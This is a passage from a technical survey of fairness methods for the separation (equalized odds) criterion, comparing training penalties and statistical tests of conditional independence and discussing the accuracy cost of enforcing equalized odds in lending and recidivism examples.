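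A low conditional mutual information, I, also limits what an auditor can detect. If two functions never exceed 1 in absolute value and have mean zero in every stratum, their average absolute covariance within strata is at most √(2I). For predictor P this limit is 0.21. The paper states the theorem for functions of the prediction alone, but if the prediction is yes-or-no and informative, the only such function with mean zero in every stratum is zero everywhere. The same bound holds if the functions may also depend on the label.

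The bound does not carry over to maximal correlation, because functions with variance 1 can take very large values on a small group. For the lender that gives a score of zero only to applicants over 90, who are one in a thousand, the maximal correlation is 1 but the mutual information is 0.008.

### Experiments with the mutual information penalty

The paper compared its penalty with six other training methods, none of which uses maximal correlation. Besides COMPAS and Adult, the data included Bank and CelebA. Bank covers 45,211 clients, and models predict which of them will open a term deposit, with marital status as the protected attribute. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and models predict whether the person is smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. In the experiment with 20 labels, models predicted people's occupations from the American Community Survey (ACS),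 with race as the protected attribute.

The penalty was the most consistent method overall but not always the best. On Bank, it kept predictions informative until the violation was nearly zero, but reducing the violation further made them much less informative. On Adult, a method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses did slightly better when decisions were drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, and the penalty did slightly better when decisions were made by applying a threshold. On COMPAS, the same method matched the penalty for random decisions, and another method did slightly better than the penalty for threshold decisions. On the ACS data, the penalty reduced violations more smoothly than the other methods, though all the models predicted occupation rather poorly.

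On CelebA, several competing methods looked fair only after thresholding, because their predicted probabilities still depended on gender among people with the same label. The paper treats this as hidden unfairness. That description is reasonable if other people will use the probabilities, but if only the thresholded decisions have any effect, an auditor should check those decisions.

An older way to train with this measure uses a discriminator, an adversary like Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's that guesses the protected attribute from the prediction and the label. *FR-Train* (2020) proves that

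I(A; Ŷ | Y) = H(A | Y) + max E[log D(A | Ŷ, Y)],

where D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a person's true group. The maximum is over all possible discriminators, so a poorly trained one underestimates the violation. Counts tend to overestimate it, which is the safer error.

### Chi-squared divergence in small batches

Averaging a dependence measure over small batches does not give its value for the whole dataset. Suppose a yes-or-no predictor satisfies separation for two groups, and each batch has ten repayers and ten defaulters. Chance differences between the groups will make the average chi-squared divergence in a batch about 0.1, more than twice predictor P's true value.

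*Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) builds on FERMI, a method that Lowy and colleagues published in 2022 to deal with this problem. FERMI's measure, exponential Rényi mutual information, is the chi-squared divergence under a new name. The printed formula leaves out the final subtraction of 1, so it equals 1 at independence instead of 0, but the constant doesn't affect training.

The paper writes the measure out only for demographic parity, and notes that equalized odds works similarly. For separation, with r standing for a value of the prediction, the measure is

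average χ² + 1 = Σ P(r, a, y)² / (P(r, y) · P(a | y)).

The squares and the division are what make batch estimates wrong. We can remove both by using the fact that p²/q is the maximum of 2wp − w²q over all numbers w. Giving each combination of prediction, attribute and label its own w turns the right-hand side into

max Σ [2w(r, a, y) · P(r, a, y) − w(r, a, y)² · P(r, y) · P(a | y)].

The model doesn't affect P(a | y), so we can compute it once from all the data. For any fixed table of w's, the rest of the expression is an average over people, which even a batch of one person estimates without bias. Training alternates between adjusting the w's to raise this expression and adjusting the model to lower it along with the loss. This resembles adversarial training, but the adversary is a table of numbers with a single best setting instead of a neural network.

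Baharlouei and Razaviyayn chose this measure partly because training with it provably converges for any batch size, though possibly to a solution that is only locally good. They added protection against changes in the population, citing evidence that classifiers trained to be fair in one American state lost accuracy and fairness in others. To provide this protection, their penalty uses the highest value the measure takes within a chosen distance of the training data's table. The method needs discrete labels and attributes.

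### Kernel measures for several attributes

Equal treatment by race and by sex does not guarantee equal treatment by both together. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, a lender approves 90% of White women and Black men but 50% of White men and Black women. If the four groups are equally large, the true positive rate is 70% for each race and each sex, so separate penalties for race and sex would both be zero among these applicants.

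*Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (Liu, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) treats all the sensitive attributes as one variable that can have both continuous and categorical components. It measures dependence with kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. Adding up many kernels centred on different points gives a large family of functions.

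Let V(Ŷ, A) stand for all the correlations between functions of the prediction and functions of the attributes in these families. Technically it is an operator, which works like a matrix with infinitely many rows and columns, and its largest singular value is the maximal correlation restricted to these functions. For separation, Liu and colleagues subtract the part that the label explains:

V(Ŷ, A | Y) = V(Ŷ, A) − V(Ŷ, Y) · V(Y, A).

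This has the same form as the numerator of a partial correlation, ρ(R, A) − ρ(R, Y) · ρ(A, Y). As with conditional maximal correlation, violations in different strata can cancel unless the functions of the attribute can also depend on the label. The method therefore replaces A with the pair (A, Y). For suitable kernels, the result is zero exactly when separation holds.

The penalty is the sum of the squared singular values of this operator. Liu and colleagues also rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1 when they report it. With rich enough kernels and unlimited data, the sum before rescaling equals χ²(Ŷ, (A, Y)) − χ²(Ŷ, Y), the same difference that Lee and colleagues' soft-HGR penalty approximates with pairs of neural networks. A closed formula gives the value, so no search is necessary, and the label can be continuous. The main drawback is that computing time grows with the cube of the number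 of people, so in practice the method uses small batches and approximates the matrices.

### The kernel penalty against maximal correlation

Liu and colleagues compared their penalty with a maximal correlation penalty that relies on density estimates, like that of Mary and colleagues. In the first four rows of the table, the attribute and label are binary, and the gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups. The last three rows have several attributes, and the gap is the rescaled kernel measure for all of them jointly. Each cell gives accuracy and then the gap. For Communities, where models predict crime rates, the cells give squared error instead of accuracy.

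| Data | No penalty | Maximal correlation | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 90%, 0.06 | 88%, 0.04 | 89%, 0.00 |
| German credit | 74%, 0.11 | 73%, 0.07 | 74%, 0.02 |
| Drug use | 80%, 0.06 | 80%, 0.01 | 80%, 0.02 |
| Adult | 84%, 0.19 | 82%, 0.08 | 83%, 0.04 |
| Communities (three racial shares) | error 0.22, 0.27 | error 0.66, 0.15 | error 0.63, 0.11 |
| Census income (age, sex, race) | 95%, 0.18 | 93%, 0.10 | 94%, 0.02 |
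| Credit card (sex, education, marriage) | 82%, 0.13 | 80%, 0.07 | 81%, 0.01 |

The kernel penalty did at least slightly better than maximal correlation on every dataset except drug use, including CelebA. When models predicted whether a person in CelebA had wavy hair, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.18 to 0.10 with maximal correlation (78% accuracy) and to 0.02 with kernels (80% accuracy).

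These results overstate the kernel method's advantage. The first four rows leave out false positive rates, so they test equal opportunity rather than equalized odds. On German credit, the gaps varied so much between runs that the difference between methods means little. The last three rows measure fairness by the quantity that the kernel method minimises. They also put maximal correlation at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues gave it a separate penalty for each attribute. That limitation comes from the density estimate, since the definition of maximal correlation allows functions of several attributes at once and a neural network could take them all as inputs.

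The 90% accuracy on COMPAS is also suspicious, because an ordinary network in a later paper on fairness penalties reached only 67%. The models in the two papers probably didn't have the same information.

### A kernel measure that misses violations

*Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) proposes a less computationally demanding measure for a binary label and attribute. It reweights the examples by label so that both groups have the first group's base rate, then compares the groups using maximum mean discrepancy. This is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over all functions of limited size in a kernel's family.

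Reweighting removes differences that come only from base rates, so the measure is zero whenever separation holds. But it can also be zero when separation is violated, because it adds the two strata together before comparing groups. The lender in the earlier example approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in one group, and 60% and 40% in the other, and half of each group repays. After reweighting, both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the measure is zero even though the decisions violate separation.

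Ni and Huo prove that when base rates are equal, their measure is equivalent to a measure of demographic parity. They infer that minimising it also enforces separation, but this example contradicts that. Computing the discrepancy separately for repayers and defaulters, then adding the squares, would fix the problem. The paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments that might have revealed the error.

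### Resampling the protected attribute

Another way to recognise separation is to compare the data with an artificial version in which it certainly holds. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, do this by giving each person a synthetic attribute, Ã:

1. Estimate the distribution of A given Y.
2. For each person, draw Ã from this distribution using only the person's label and ignoring the prediction. The prediction is then independent of Ã given Y.
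3. Train a discriminator to tell the real triples (Ŷ, A, Y) from the synthetic ones (Ŷ, Ã, Y).
4. Train the model to predict well while making the discriminator fail.

The real and synthetic triples have the same distribution exactly when separation holds. The method works for continuous labels and attributes, and the discriminator can detect differences in spread as well as in averages. With a perfect discriminator, the penalty equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, up to a constant. This divergence is again an average over strata, so it gives little weight to a rare label.

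Romano and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data in which 90% of people belong to one group. The outcome depends on the second of two features for the majority and on the first for the minority. The best model would do equally well for both groups, but a model that minimises average error without knowing the group will mostly learn the relationship that holds for the majority.

Estimating the distribution of A given Y is the difficult step when A has several components of different types. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, avoid this step by exchanging real attributes between people. Suppose a 60-year-old repaid a loan and a 25-year-old defaulted, and that 80% of 60-year-olds and 50% of 25-year-olds repay. The actual pairing of ages with outcomes has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With the ages exchanged, the probability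 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The method should therefore exchange them 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 20% of the time.

This calculation of the odds uses the distribution of Y given A, which is much easier to estimate than the distribution of A given Y because Y has only one component. By Bayes' rule, both give the same odds. Each person's attributes are exchanged together, which preserves the relationships between them. If separation holds, the exchanged data have the same distribution as the real data. The converse holds only approximately, but the approximation improves as the sample grows.

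### Results for FairICP

Lai and Guan's method appeared at a machine learning conference under the name *FairICP* (2025). In the 2024 version's simulations, with 500 training cases and up to ten attributes, its results stayed close to those of a variant that used the true distribution of Y given A. Its advantage over the original resampling method grew with the number of attributes.

On the Communities data, Lai and Guan compared FairICP with original resampling and with Mary and colleagues' maximal correlation penalty over 100 random splits. They measured violations of separation by the kernel partial correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when separation holds. None of the three methods minimises this measure, so the comparison is more neutral than Liu and colleagues'. FairICP gave better combinations of error and fairness, especially when it protected the shares of Black,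 Hispanic and Asian residents together rather than only the share of Black residents. But here too, the maximal correlation penalty was an average of separate values for the three attributes.

The advantage nearly disappeared on COMPAS, where race and sex were binary attributes. FairICP, maximal correlation and a method designed for binary decisions performed about equally well. Maximal correlation did slightly worse only when Lai and Guan measured violations by gaps in true and false positive rates.

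### Penalties that ignore the label

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the distributions of scores in two groups, p and q, with the measure

D(p, q) = −log[(∫ p·q)² / (∫ p² · ∫ q²)].

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is zero exactly when p and q are the same, which is when demographic parity holds. The main comparison includes four other penalties: the gap in average predictions, the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' internal representations, a kernel measure called HSIC, and mutual information. None of the four uses the label or is a maximal correlation, so the experiments can't show whether the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is better than HGR at enforcing separation.

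They do show how badly parity penalties can perform by other standards. For gender in the Adult data, the ordinary network had a gap of 16.5 percentage points in acceptance rates and 8.4 in true positive rates. The four rival penalties cut the acceptance gap to less than 3 points but raised the true positive gap to between 12 and 20. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced both, to 2.4 and about 2.3 points. But men and women in this dataset have different base rates, so a useful predictor with nearly equal acceptance and true positive rates must have unequal false positive rates, and therefore still violates separation.

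The Cauchy-Schwarz paper also argues that its measure gives a "tighter" bound than Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is never larger for normal distributions. For those distributions, a small Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse. The penalty would measure separation if it were applied separately to each group of examples with the same true label.

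The same caution applies to null-space projection, which Störck and colleagues extended to kernel methods for continuous attributes in 2025. Projection removes the directions in the features that predict the attribute. The standard form doesn't use the label, so it is suited to demographic parity. To be suited to separation, it would first have to subtract the parts of both the features and the attribute that the label predicts.

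### Choosing a measure

The table compares the main options. "Direct" means that a formula gives the penalty without an inner search.

| Penalty | Label | Attributes | Does zero mean separation? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared on a grid (Mary and colleagues) | Any | Any type, but few | Yes, apart from smoothing errors | Direct |
| HGR with networks (Grari and colleagues) | Few values | Any type | Yes, if the networks are flexible enough | Adversarial, one pair of networks per label |
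| Conditional mutual information from counts | Discrete | Discrete | For decisions; for scores, only equal averages | Direct |
| FERMI | Discrete | Discrete | Yes, for discrete predictions | Search over a table, works with small batches |
| Conditional kernel measure (Liu and colleagues) | Any | Several, mixed types | Yes, with suitable kernels | Direct, but slow for large batches |
| Kernel-based equalized odds (Ni and Huo) | Binary | Binary | No | Direct |
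| Resampling (Romano and colleagues) | Any | Any type, preferably one | Yes, with an ideal discriminator | Adversarial |
| FairICP (Lai and Guan) | Any | Several, mixed types | In large samples, with an ideal discriminator | Adversarial |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | Ignored | Groups | No, it means parity | Direct |

When all the variables are discrete, it is best to estimate dependence from counts. Conditional mutual information is the simplest penalty if every batch contains plenty of people from each group in each stratum. Otherwise, FERMI is safer. Both average over the strata, so a hospital that cares most about rare emergencies should give that stratum extra weight. Whichever penalty it used, the hospital can also compute the maximal correlation in each stratum exactly from the trained model's decisions and report it.

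For one continuous attribute and a label with few values, maximal correlation within each stratum remains a good choice. Its value limits how much true or false positive rates can vary with age, and each stratum can have its own weight. If there are several attributes or the networks overfit, resampling is an alternative. It is easier here than in general because one can create synthetic attributes for a repayer by copying all the attributes of another repayer chosen at random, without estimating any distribution.

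When all the variables are continuous, the conditional kernel measure is the most practical starting point because it requires neither strata nor an adversary. FairICP is the main alternative, especially with many attributes, though it requires a good estimate of the distribution of Y given A. Both did better than density-based maximal correlation on the Communities data, but Lai and Guan's 2024 experiments didn't include the kernel penalty, so there is little basis for ranking the two. Whichever method a developer uses, it is best to score the finished model with a measure that training did not minimise.

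## Can data show that separation holds?

Suppose a lender tests predictor S on 2,400 new applicants, and S approves exactly 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Every measure of departure from separation is zero in this sample. But the sample contains only 720 repayers from group a and 360 from group b, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in true positive rates runs from −5 to 5 percentage points. The rates in the whole population could easily be 82% and 78%. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 60,000 applicants, and no number of applicants would show that the difference is exactly zero.

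A low estimate is evidence for separation only if a real violation would probably have produced a higher one. A statistical test assumes that separation holds and rejects that hypothesis if the data would then be too surprising. Analysts usually try to keep the test's false alarm rate, the probability that it rejects separation when separation holds, to 5%. The test's power is the probability that it rejects separation when separation fails. A test with little power seldom detects a violation, so passing it is only weak evidence that separation holds.

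### Small strata look dependent

Chance alone makes most estimates of dependence too high. Suppose a label stratum contains 50 people, and an auditor sorts their scores into 10 bins and their ages into 5. The table has as many cells as there are people. With n people, K score bins and M attribute bins, the expected chi-squared divergence under exact separation is

(K − 1) · (M − 1) / (n − 1) = 9 × 4 / 49 = 0.73.

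This is four times the average chi-squared of predictor C, which violates separation badly. The estimated maximal correlation is too high as well. A table with five columns has at most four singular values after the trivial one, and their squares add up to the chi-squared divergence. If the divergence is 0.73, the largest of these singular values, which is the maximal correlation, must be at least √(0.73/4), or about 0.43.

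The excess remains after averaging over strata and grows with the number of strata, as it does for conditional mutual information. Each stratum, whatever its size, adds about (K − 1)(M − 1) divided by the total number of people.

An auditor can find out how much dependence to expect from chance by shuffling the attribute:

1. Compute the chosen measure on the real data.
2. Within each label stratum, reassign the attribute values to people at random, leaving predictions and labels alone.
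3. Recompute the measure, and repeat 999 times.
4. Reject separation if the real value is among the highest 5% of all 1,000.

If separation holds, every ordering of the attribute values within a stratum is equally likely, so the real data are equivalent to one more random shuffle, and the false alarm rate is at most 5% at any sample size. This permutation test works for any type of attribute and any measure, though a measure that relies on neural networks requires training new ones for every shuffle. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that, for discrete labels, some tests keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level and detect every violation with enough data.

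### Functions that miss dependence

A permutation test cannot detect dependence that its measure misses. If the ages and scores of repayers are spread evenly over a disc, they are dependent but their Pearson correlation is zero, so a test based on that correlation will rarely reject separation, even with a million applicants.

Allowing more functions f and g makes such misses less likely but also makes it easier to fit noise. One way to avoid fitting noise is to choose f and g using half of the data and compute their correlation on the other half. Because the second half wasn't used to choose f and g, the result estimates their population correlation without being inflated by the fitting. The true maximal correlation is at least as high as that population correlation and can be much higher.

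When the attribute is continuous, data can't give a comparable upper bound on maximal correlation without some assumption about rare groups. A group that makes up one millionth of the population can raise it to 1, and a sample of 10,000 will probably include no one from that group. Data can still show that error rates in specified groups are close together.

### Auditing a model with a discrete label

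For a discrete label and a few groups, an audit can be simple:

1. Take data that nobody used to train or tune the model. Choose the groups and the largest tolerable gap before looking at the results.
2. For each group and label, report the number of people, the error rate and a confidence interval.
3. Compute the gaps between groups within each stratum, with their own intervals.
4. Widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.
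5. Report a violation if an interval excludes zero, and adequate agreement if every interval lies within the tolerance. Otherwise, report that the data are inconclusive.

In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the false positive rates for Black and White defendants differ by 21 percentage points (95% interval: 18 to 25), so sampling error can't explain the gap. With a tolerance of 3 points, the result for predictor S would be inconclusive, even though its estimated gaps are zero.

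Step 4 includes a correction because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With five groups and two labels, comparing each group with everyone else takes ten tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten is run at the 0.5% level. A single permutation test on a measure that covers all groups and strata needs no correction, but it doesn't show which group is worse off.

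Small groups need different intervals. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use the normal approximation only if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, they start from a flat prior over the possible rates, update it with the observed counts, and take the middle 95% of the resulting distribution of gaps. They developed the method for demographic parity, but an auditor can apply it within each stratum.

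They also work out when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the data can show that it is at a disadvantage. Within a stratum, only the group members with that label count toward the minimum. A group of 100 applicants with 20 defaulters may be large enough for an audit of acceptance rates but too small for one of false positive rates. An audit should therefore report stratum sizes even where it finds no significant gap.

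### Cross-validation folds are not extra people

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) illustrates how an audit can overstate its evidence. Joshi split the data into 250 parts, or folds, and trained four kinds of model to predict which people released from prison would reoffend. Each model was trained 250 times, with a different fold held out each time. Joshi then treated the 250 held-out rates for Black people and the 250 for White people as two samples and compared their averages with a t-test.

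A "positive" prediction here is that a person will not reoffend. For gradient boosting, the most accurate model, the true positive rate was 5.4 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people, and the false positive rate was 2.2 points higher. The test statistics were 64 and 39, and a value of about 2 usually counts as significant.

These statistics are implausibly large for the number of people in the dataset. Joshi reports 250,000 observations, but the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which published the dataset, describes roughly 26,000 people, and the American Statistical Association's *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset* gives 25,835. The study's own prediction tables cover 25,750 people, or 103 per fold.

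In those tables, gradient boosting made a positive prediction for 4,453 of 10,949 White people and 5,326 of 14,801 Black people, a gap of 4.7 points. Counting each person once gives a standard error of 0.6 points and a test statistic of about 8, but Joshi reports 84. A statistic of 84 would require each group's rate to vary by less than 1 point between folds. A fold contains only about 44 White and 59 Black people, so one person changes a rate by about 2 points.

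A statistic of 8 is still strong evidence, and the larger gaps in error rates are probably real too, but the smaller ones are doubtful. Joshi calls a gap of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rates of logistic regression statistically significant, but that gap amounts to at most 15 of the 14,801 Black people in the data.

Using more folds makes each fold's rates noisier, so it should not make the overall result more certain. Any two of the 250 models also share nearly all their training data, so comparing them reveals little about how the gaps would change with a new training set. Joshi uses the Bonferroni correction to account for testing the two error rates in equalized odds, but not for testing four models and many other criteria. Most of the tests are also one-sided and can detect only harm to Black people, but a gap in either direction violates separation.

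### Labels that no two people share

If the label is continuous, such as the amount a borrower repaid, each stratum contains one person, so the auditor can't shuffle within it. The auditor has to pool people with similar labels, either by dividing the label into bins or by smoothing. Pooling can make separation look violated when it holds, as can the density estimates used in training.

Take the standardised, jointly normal score R, age A and amount repaid Y from earlier, with correlations of 0.8 between R and Y, 0.5 between A and Y, and the 0.4 between R and A that separation requires. Now cut the label at its median. Among people above the median, Y still has a variance of 1 − 2/π, or 0.363, which gives

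covariance of R and A = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.363 = 0.145

variance of R = 0.64 × 0.363 + 0.36 = 0.593

variance of A = 0.25 × 0.363 + 0.75 = 0.841.

The correlation is therefore 0.145 / √(0.593 × 0.841) = 0.21, and the same below the median. Even within the upper half, people who repaid more tend to be older and have higher scores. With 1,000 people in each half, a permutation test within the halves would almost certainly reject separation, even though the predictor satisfies it.

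Binning can also hide a violation. If the correlation between score and age were 0.255 instead of 0.4, the conditional maximal correlation would be 0.28, but score and age would be uncorrelated within each half.

Finer bins reduce the problem slowly. With four equal bins, the predictor that satisfies separation has a correlation of 0.03 in each middle bin but 0.15 in each outer bin. With ten bins, the correlation in the outermost bins is still 0.11, because the most extreme tenth of a normal distribution is widely spread. Finer bins also hold fewer people. Dividing 1,000 people into 20 label bins leaves 50 in each, and in strata of that size, chance alone produced a chi-squared divergence of 0.73.

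### No test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no choice of bins or smoothing can solve this problem in general. If the label is continuous and a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies separation, then its power is at most 5% against every continuous distribution that violates it. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds at every sample size and still applies if the score and the attribute are discrete.

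The proof works by hiding the score inside the label. If a lender's scores violate separation, we can copy each borrower's score into distant decimal places of the amount repaid. A borrower who repaid 4,312.57 and scored 0.83 now has the label 4,312.5700000083. The labels have barely changed, so a test will nearly always give the same result as before. But the score can be read exactly from the new label, so separation now holds, because among people with the same label the score adds no information about the attribute. A test that often rejected separation on the original data will therefore often reject it on the new data, where it holds. Shah and Peters add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, and they need a longer argument for tests with very irregular rejection rules.

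Real repayments don't contain hidden scores, but the theorem still matters because it shows that a test of separation needs an assumption about how the score and attribute vary with the label. The data used for the test can't fully verify that assumption.

Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For any one distribution that satisfies separation, the false alarm rate falls to 5% as the sample grows, but the sample size needed may differ between distributions. In 2026, Sutherland settled an open question by proving that no test with this guarantee can eventually detect every violation.

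The proof divides the label's range into thin strips. In odd-numbered strips, everyone is young and has a low score, and in even-numbered strips, everyone is old and has a high score. Age and score are independent within each strip, so separation holds. But if the strips are too thin for the test to tell apart, age and score appear to rise together at every label value. Sutherland also shows that a test can meet the weaker guarantee and, with enough data, detect every violation above a size chosen in advance, though there is no general rule for how much data is enough.

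### Assumptions that make testing possible

An auditor can test separation if she knows the distribution of the attribute given the label. She can then draw synthetic attributes from it and compare them with the real ones, as in the resampling method for training. She can also test separation if the joint distribution of score and attribute changes only gradually with the label, because she can then treat people with similar labels as if they had the same label.

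Shah and Peters propose a test that depends instead on accurate prediction. Their generalised covariance measure uses any regression method to predict the score from the label and the attribute from the label. It then multiplies each person's two prediction errors to get a product e, and computes

T = √n · (mean of e) / (standard deviation of e).

If separation holds, T is approximately standard normal as long as the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, so each error can shrink quite slowly. With a single continuous label, standard methods can usually meet this condition if the average score and average attribute do not jump as the label changes.

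The test has power only if the average covariance within strata is not zero, so it can miss violations with opposite signs at different labels. Testing instead whether the prediction errors are fully independent can cause false alarms. Suppose R = Y · N₁ and A = Y · N₂, where Y, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. Separation holds, and the best prediction of both R and A from Y is always zero, so the errors are R and A. These errors are dependent because both tend to be large in magnitude when Y is, and their squares have a correlation of 0.25.

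### Kernel tests in practice

Kernel tests detect more kinds of violation because they compare the prediction errors for many functions of the score and attribute, and weight parts of the label's range differently. They have a reputation for raising too many false alarms. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces this to errors in the regressions that estimate each function's average at each label. If an auditor knew the true averages, she could easily construct a kernel test that has a guaranteed false alarm rate and detects any violation given enough data.

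When both regressions err at the same labels, their errors look like dependence between score and attribute. Collecting more test data without improving the regressions makes a false rejection of separation more likely, because the rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the false dependence stays the same size.

In simulations with three conditioning variables, He and colleagues used 200 cases to fit the regressions and 200 to run the test. The false alarm rate should have been 5%, but it was 21% when the two tested variables depended on the same conditioning variable and 10% when they depended on different ones. An audit of separation usually conditions on only one variable, the label, which makes the regressions easier. But the score and the attribute then both depend on the label, as in the simulations with more false alarms.

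The test's power depends on how finely it compares labels. In another simulation, the correlation between the two variables alternated between positive and negative as the conditioning variable changed. The generalised covariance measure missed this dependence entirely. A kernel test detected it if the kernel was narrow enough to separate the positive regions from the negative ones but wide enough to include sufficient data. Choosing the width that gave the strongest signal increased power, but with 200 training cases it also increased false alarms, because the strongest signal sometimes came from regression errors. With 1,000 training cases, the false alarm rate stayed under control at every width.

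A test by He and colleagues on photographs of faces shows how much the result can depend on the regression. They tested whether a full photograph helps predict a person's age if one already has the same photograph with one region masked. With a network pretrained on other images, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the masked regions didn't matter. When they trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region.

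### Testing as the data arrive

An auditor of a model already in use may want to check the data every week and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test every week would eventually produce a false alarm. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets against conditional independence. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each batch of data her wealth is multiplied by

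1 + λ · V,

where λ is the fraction of her wealth that she bets and V is the payoff. If the average payoff is never positive when separation holds, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. She can therefore check after every batch, reject separation if her wealth reaches 20, and still have a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

The payoff uses a kernel statistic to measure how well the dependence in the new batch matches that in earlier data. Dividing by the size of the earlier dependence makes the typical payoff about 1 when there is a violation, even a weak one. The method then subtracts a small correction and cuts off losses at −1, so that wealth can't become negative.

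The 5% guarantee is exact only if the auditor knows the true averages given the label. Otherwise, regression errors and approximations in the correction can make the average payoff slightly positive. If it is at most U, the false alarm rate after T batches is at most

0.05 · exp(sum of λ · U over the T batches).

If λ · U is 0.01 in every batch, this bound is 14% after 100 batches and reaches 100% after 300. Better regressions reduce U, but part of U depends on the batch size and remains even when the regressions are perfect.

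In the experiments, the test usually raised fewer false alarms than three earlier sequential tests while keeping high power. One experiment used ProPublica's data on car insurance in California, Texas, Missouri and Illinois to test whether premiums were independent of whether a neighbourhood had a large minority population, given the drivers' risk. This is closely related to separation but not the same, because it conditions on estimated risk rather than actual claims.

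To measure false alarms, He and Sutherland grouped records with similar risk and shuffled the premiums within each group, which makes the premiums independent of the neighbourhood given risk. Two of the earlier tests raised false alarms almost every time, and the third seldom did but had little power on the real data. The new test had few false alarms in all four states and at least competitive power. However, the verdict for each state was a majority vote over its insurance companies, which hides many errors in the individual results. If a test had a 20% false alarm rate for each of 11 companies, and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time. An auditor who tests a single insurer has no majority vote to reduce the error rate.

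## What does separation cost, and can it always be reached?

A lender can always remove a violation of separation by deciding every application by lottery. How much predictive value it has to give up to satisfy separation depends on what information the features contain, whether the lender may leave some decisions to chance, and how many values the label has.

### A point that every group can reach

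On the earlier graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, a group's rates move along a curve as the lender lowers its threshold, from (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. This is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The lender can also pick one of two thresholds at random for each applicant. The resulting rates are weighted averages of two points on the curve, so they lie on the straight line between them. In this way the lender can reach every point between the curve and the diagonal.

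Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point on the graph. Hardt and colleagues show that the groups can all reach any point that lies under every group's curve. Different groups may need different thresholds to reach the chosen point, and a group whose curve passes above it also needs randomised decisions. Equal opportunity requires only the same height on the graph, so with continuous scores, one threshold per group is enough.

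Predictor C, which satisfies sufficiency, approves everyone with a strong credit history and nobody else. Its false and true positive rates are 33% and 89% in group a, and 5% and 44% in group b. To bring the groups together, the lender can approve only a share p of the strong histories in group a, and add a share q of the weak histories in group b. The rates match when

true positives: 8p/9 = 4/9 + 5q/9

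false positives: p/3 = 1/21 + 20q/21.

The solution is p = 0.6 and q = 0.16, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 53% and a false positive rate of 20%. No rule that uses only credit history and group satisfies equalized odds with higher accuracy, but accuracy still falls from 80% to 68%. An applicant with a strong history is certain to get a loan in group b but has a 60% chance in group a.

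Predictor S satisfies equalized odds at 80% and 20%, which is above both groups' curves, so it must use information that credit histories do not contain. The loss from requiring separation here comes as much from the poor data as from the criterion.

### Adjusting a finished model or training a new one

This adjustment, called post-processing, uses only each person's score and group, plus an estimate of how scores, groups and labels occur together, so the lender does not have to retrain the model. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible one given the features and the group, adjusting it gives the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. If the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted predictor is also close to the best that satisfies equalized odds.

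In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show that adjusting a finished predictor can be highly suboptimal. They give a nearly optimal method for learning from a finite sample, argue that it is computationally intractable, and suggest a relaxation based on second moments. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) prove that adjusting yes-or-no decisions can never do better than training with the fairness constraint from the start, and will often do worse.

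These results are compatible with the guarantee, which applies to the best possible score. A yes-or-no decision omits most of the information in the score, and a model learned from limited data may be far from the best one. *Classification* notes that gradient boosted decision trees are often nearly optimal on large tables of data, and adjusting thresholds should work well there. The common objection to adjusting them is that the lender must openly apply different thresholds to different groups.

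### Profit in a study of credit scores

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of separation using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, so a bad loan loses about 4.6 times what a good one earns. The table's second column gives the highest profit under each requirement, as a percentage of what the lender could earn by setting the most profitable threshold for each group.

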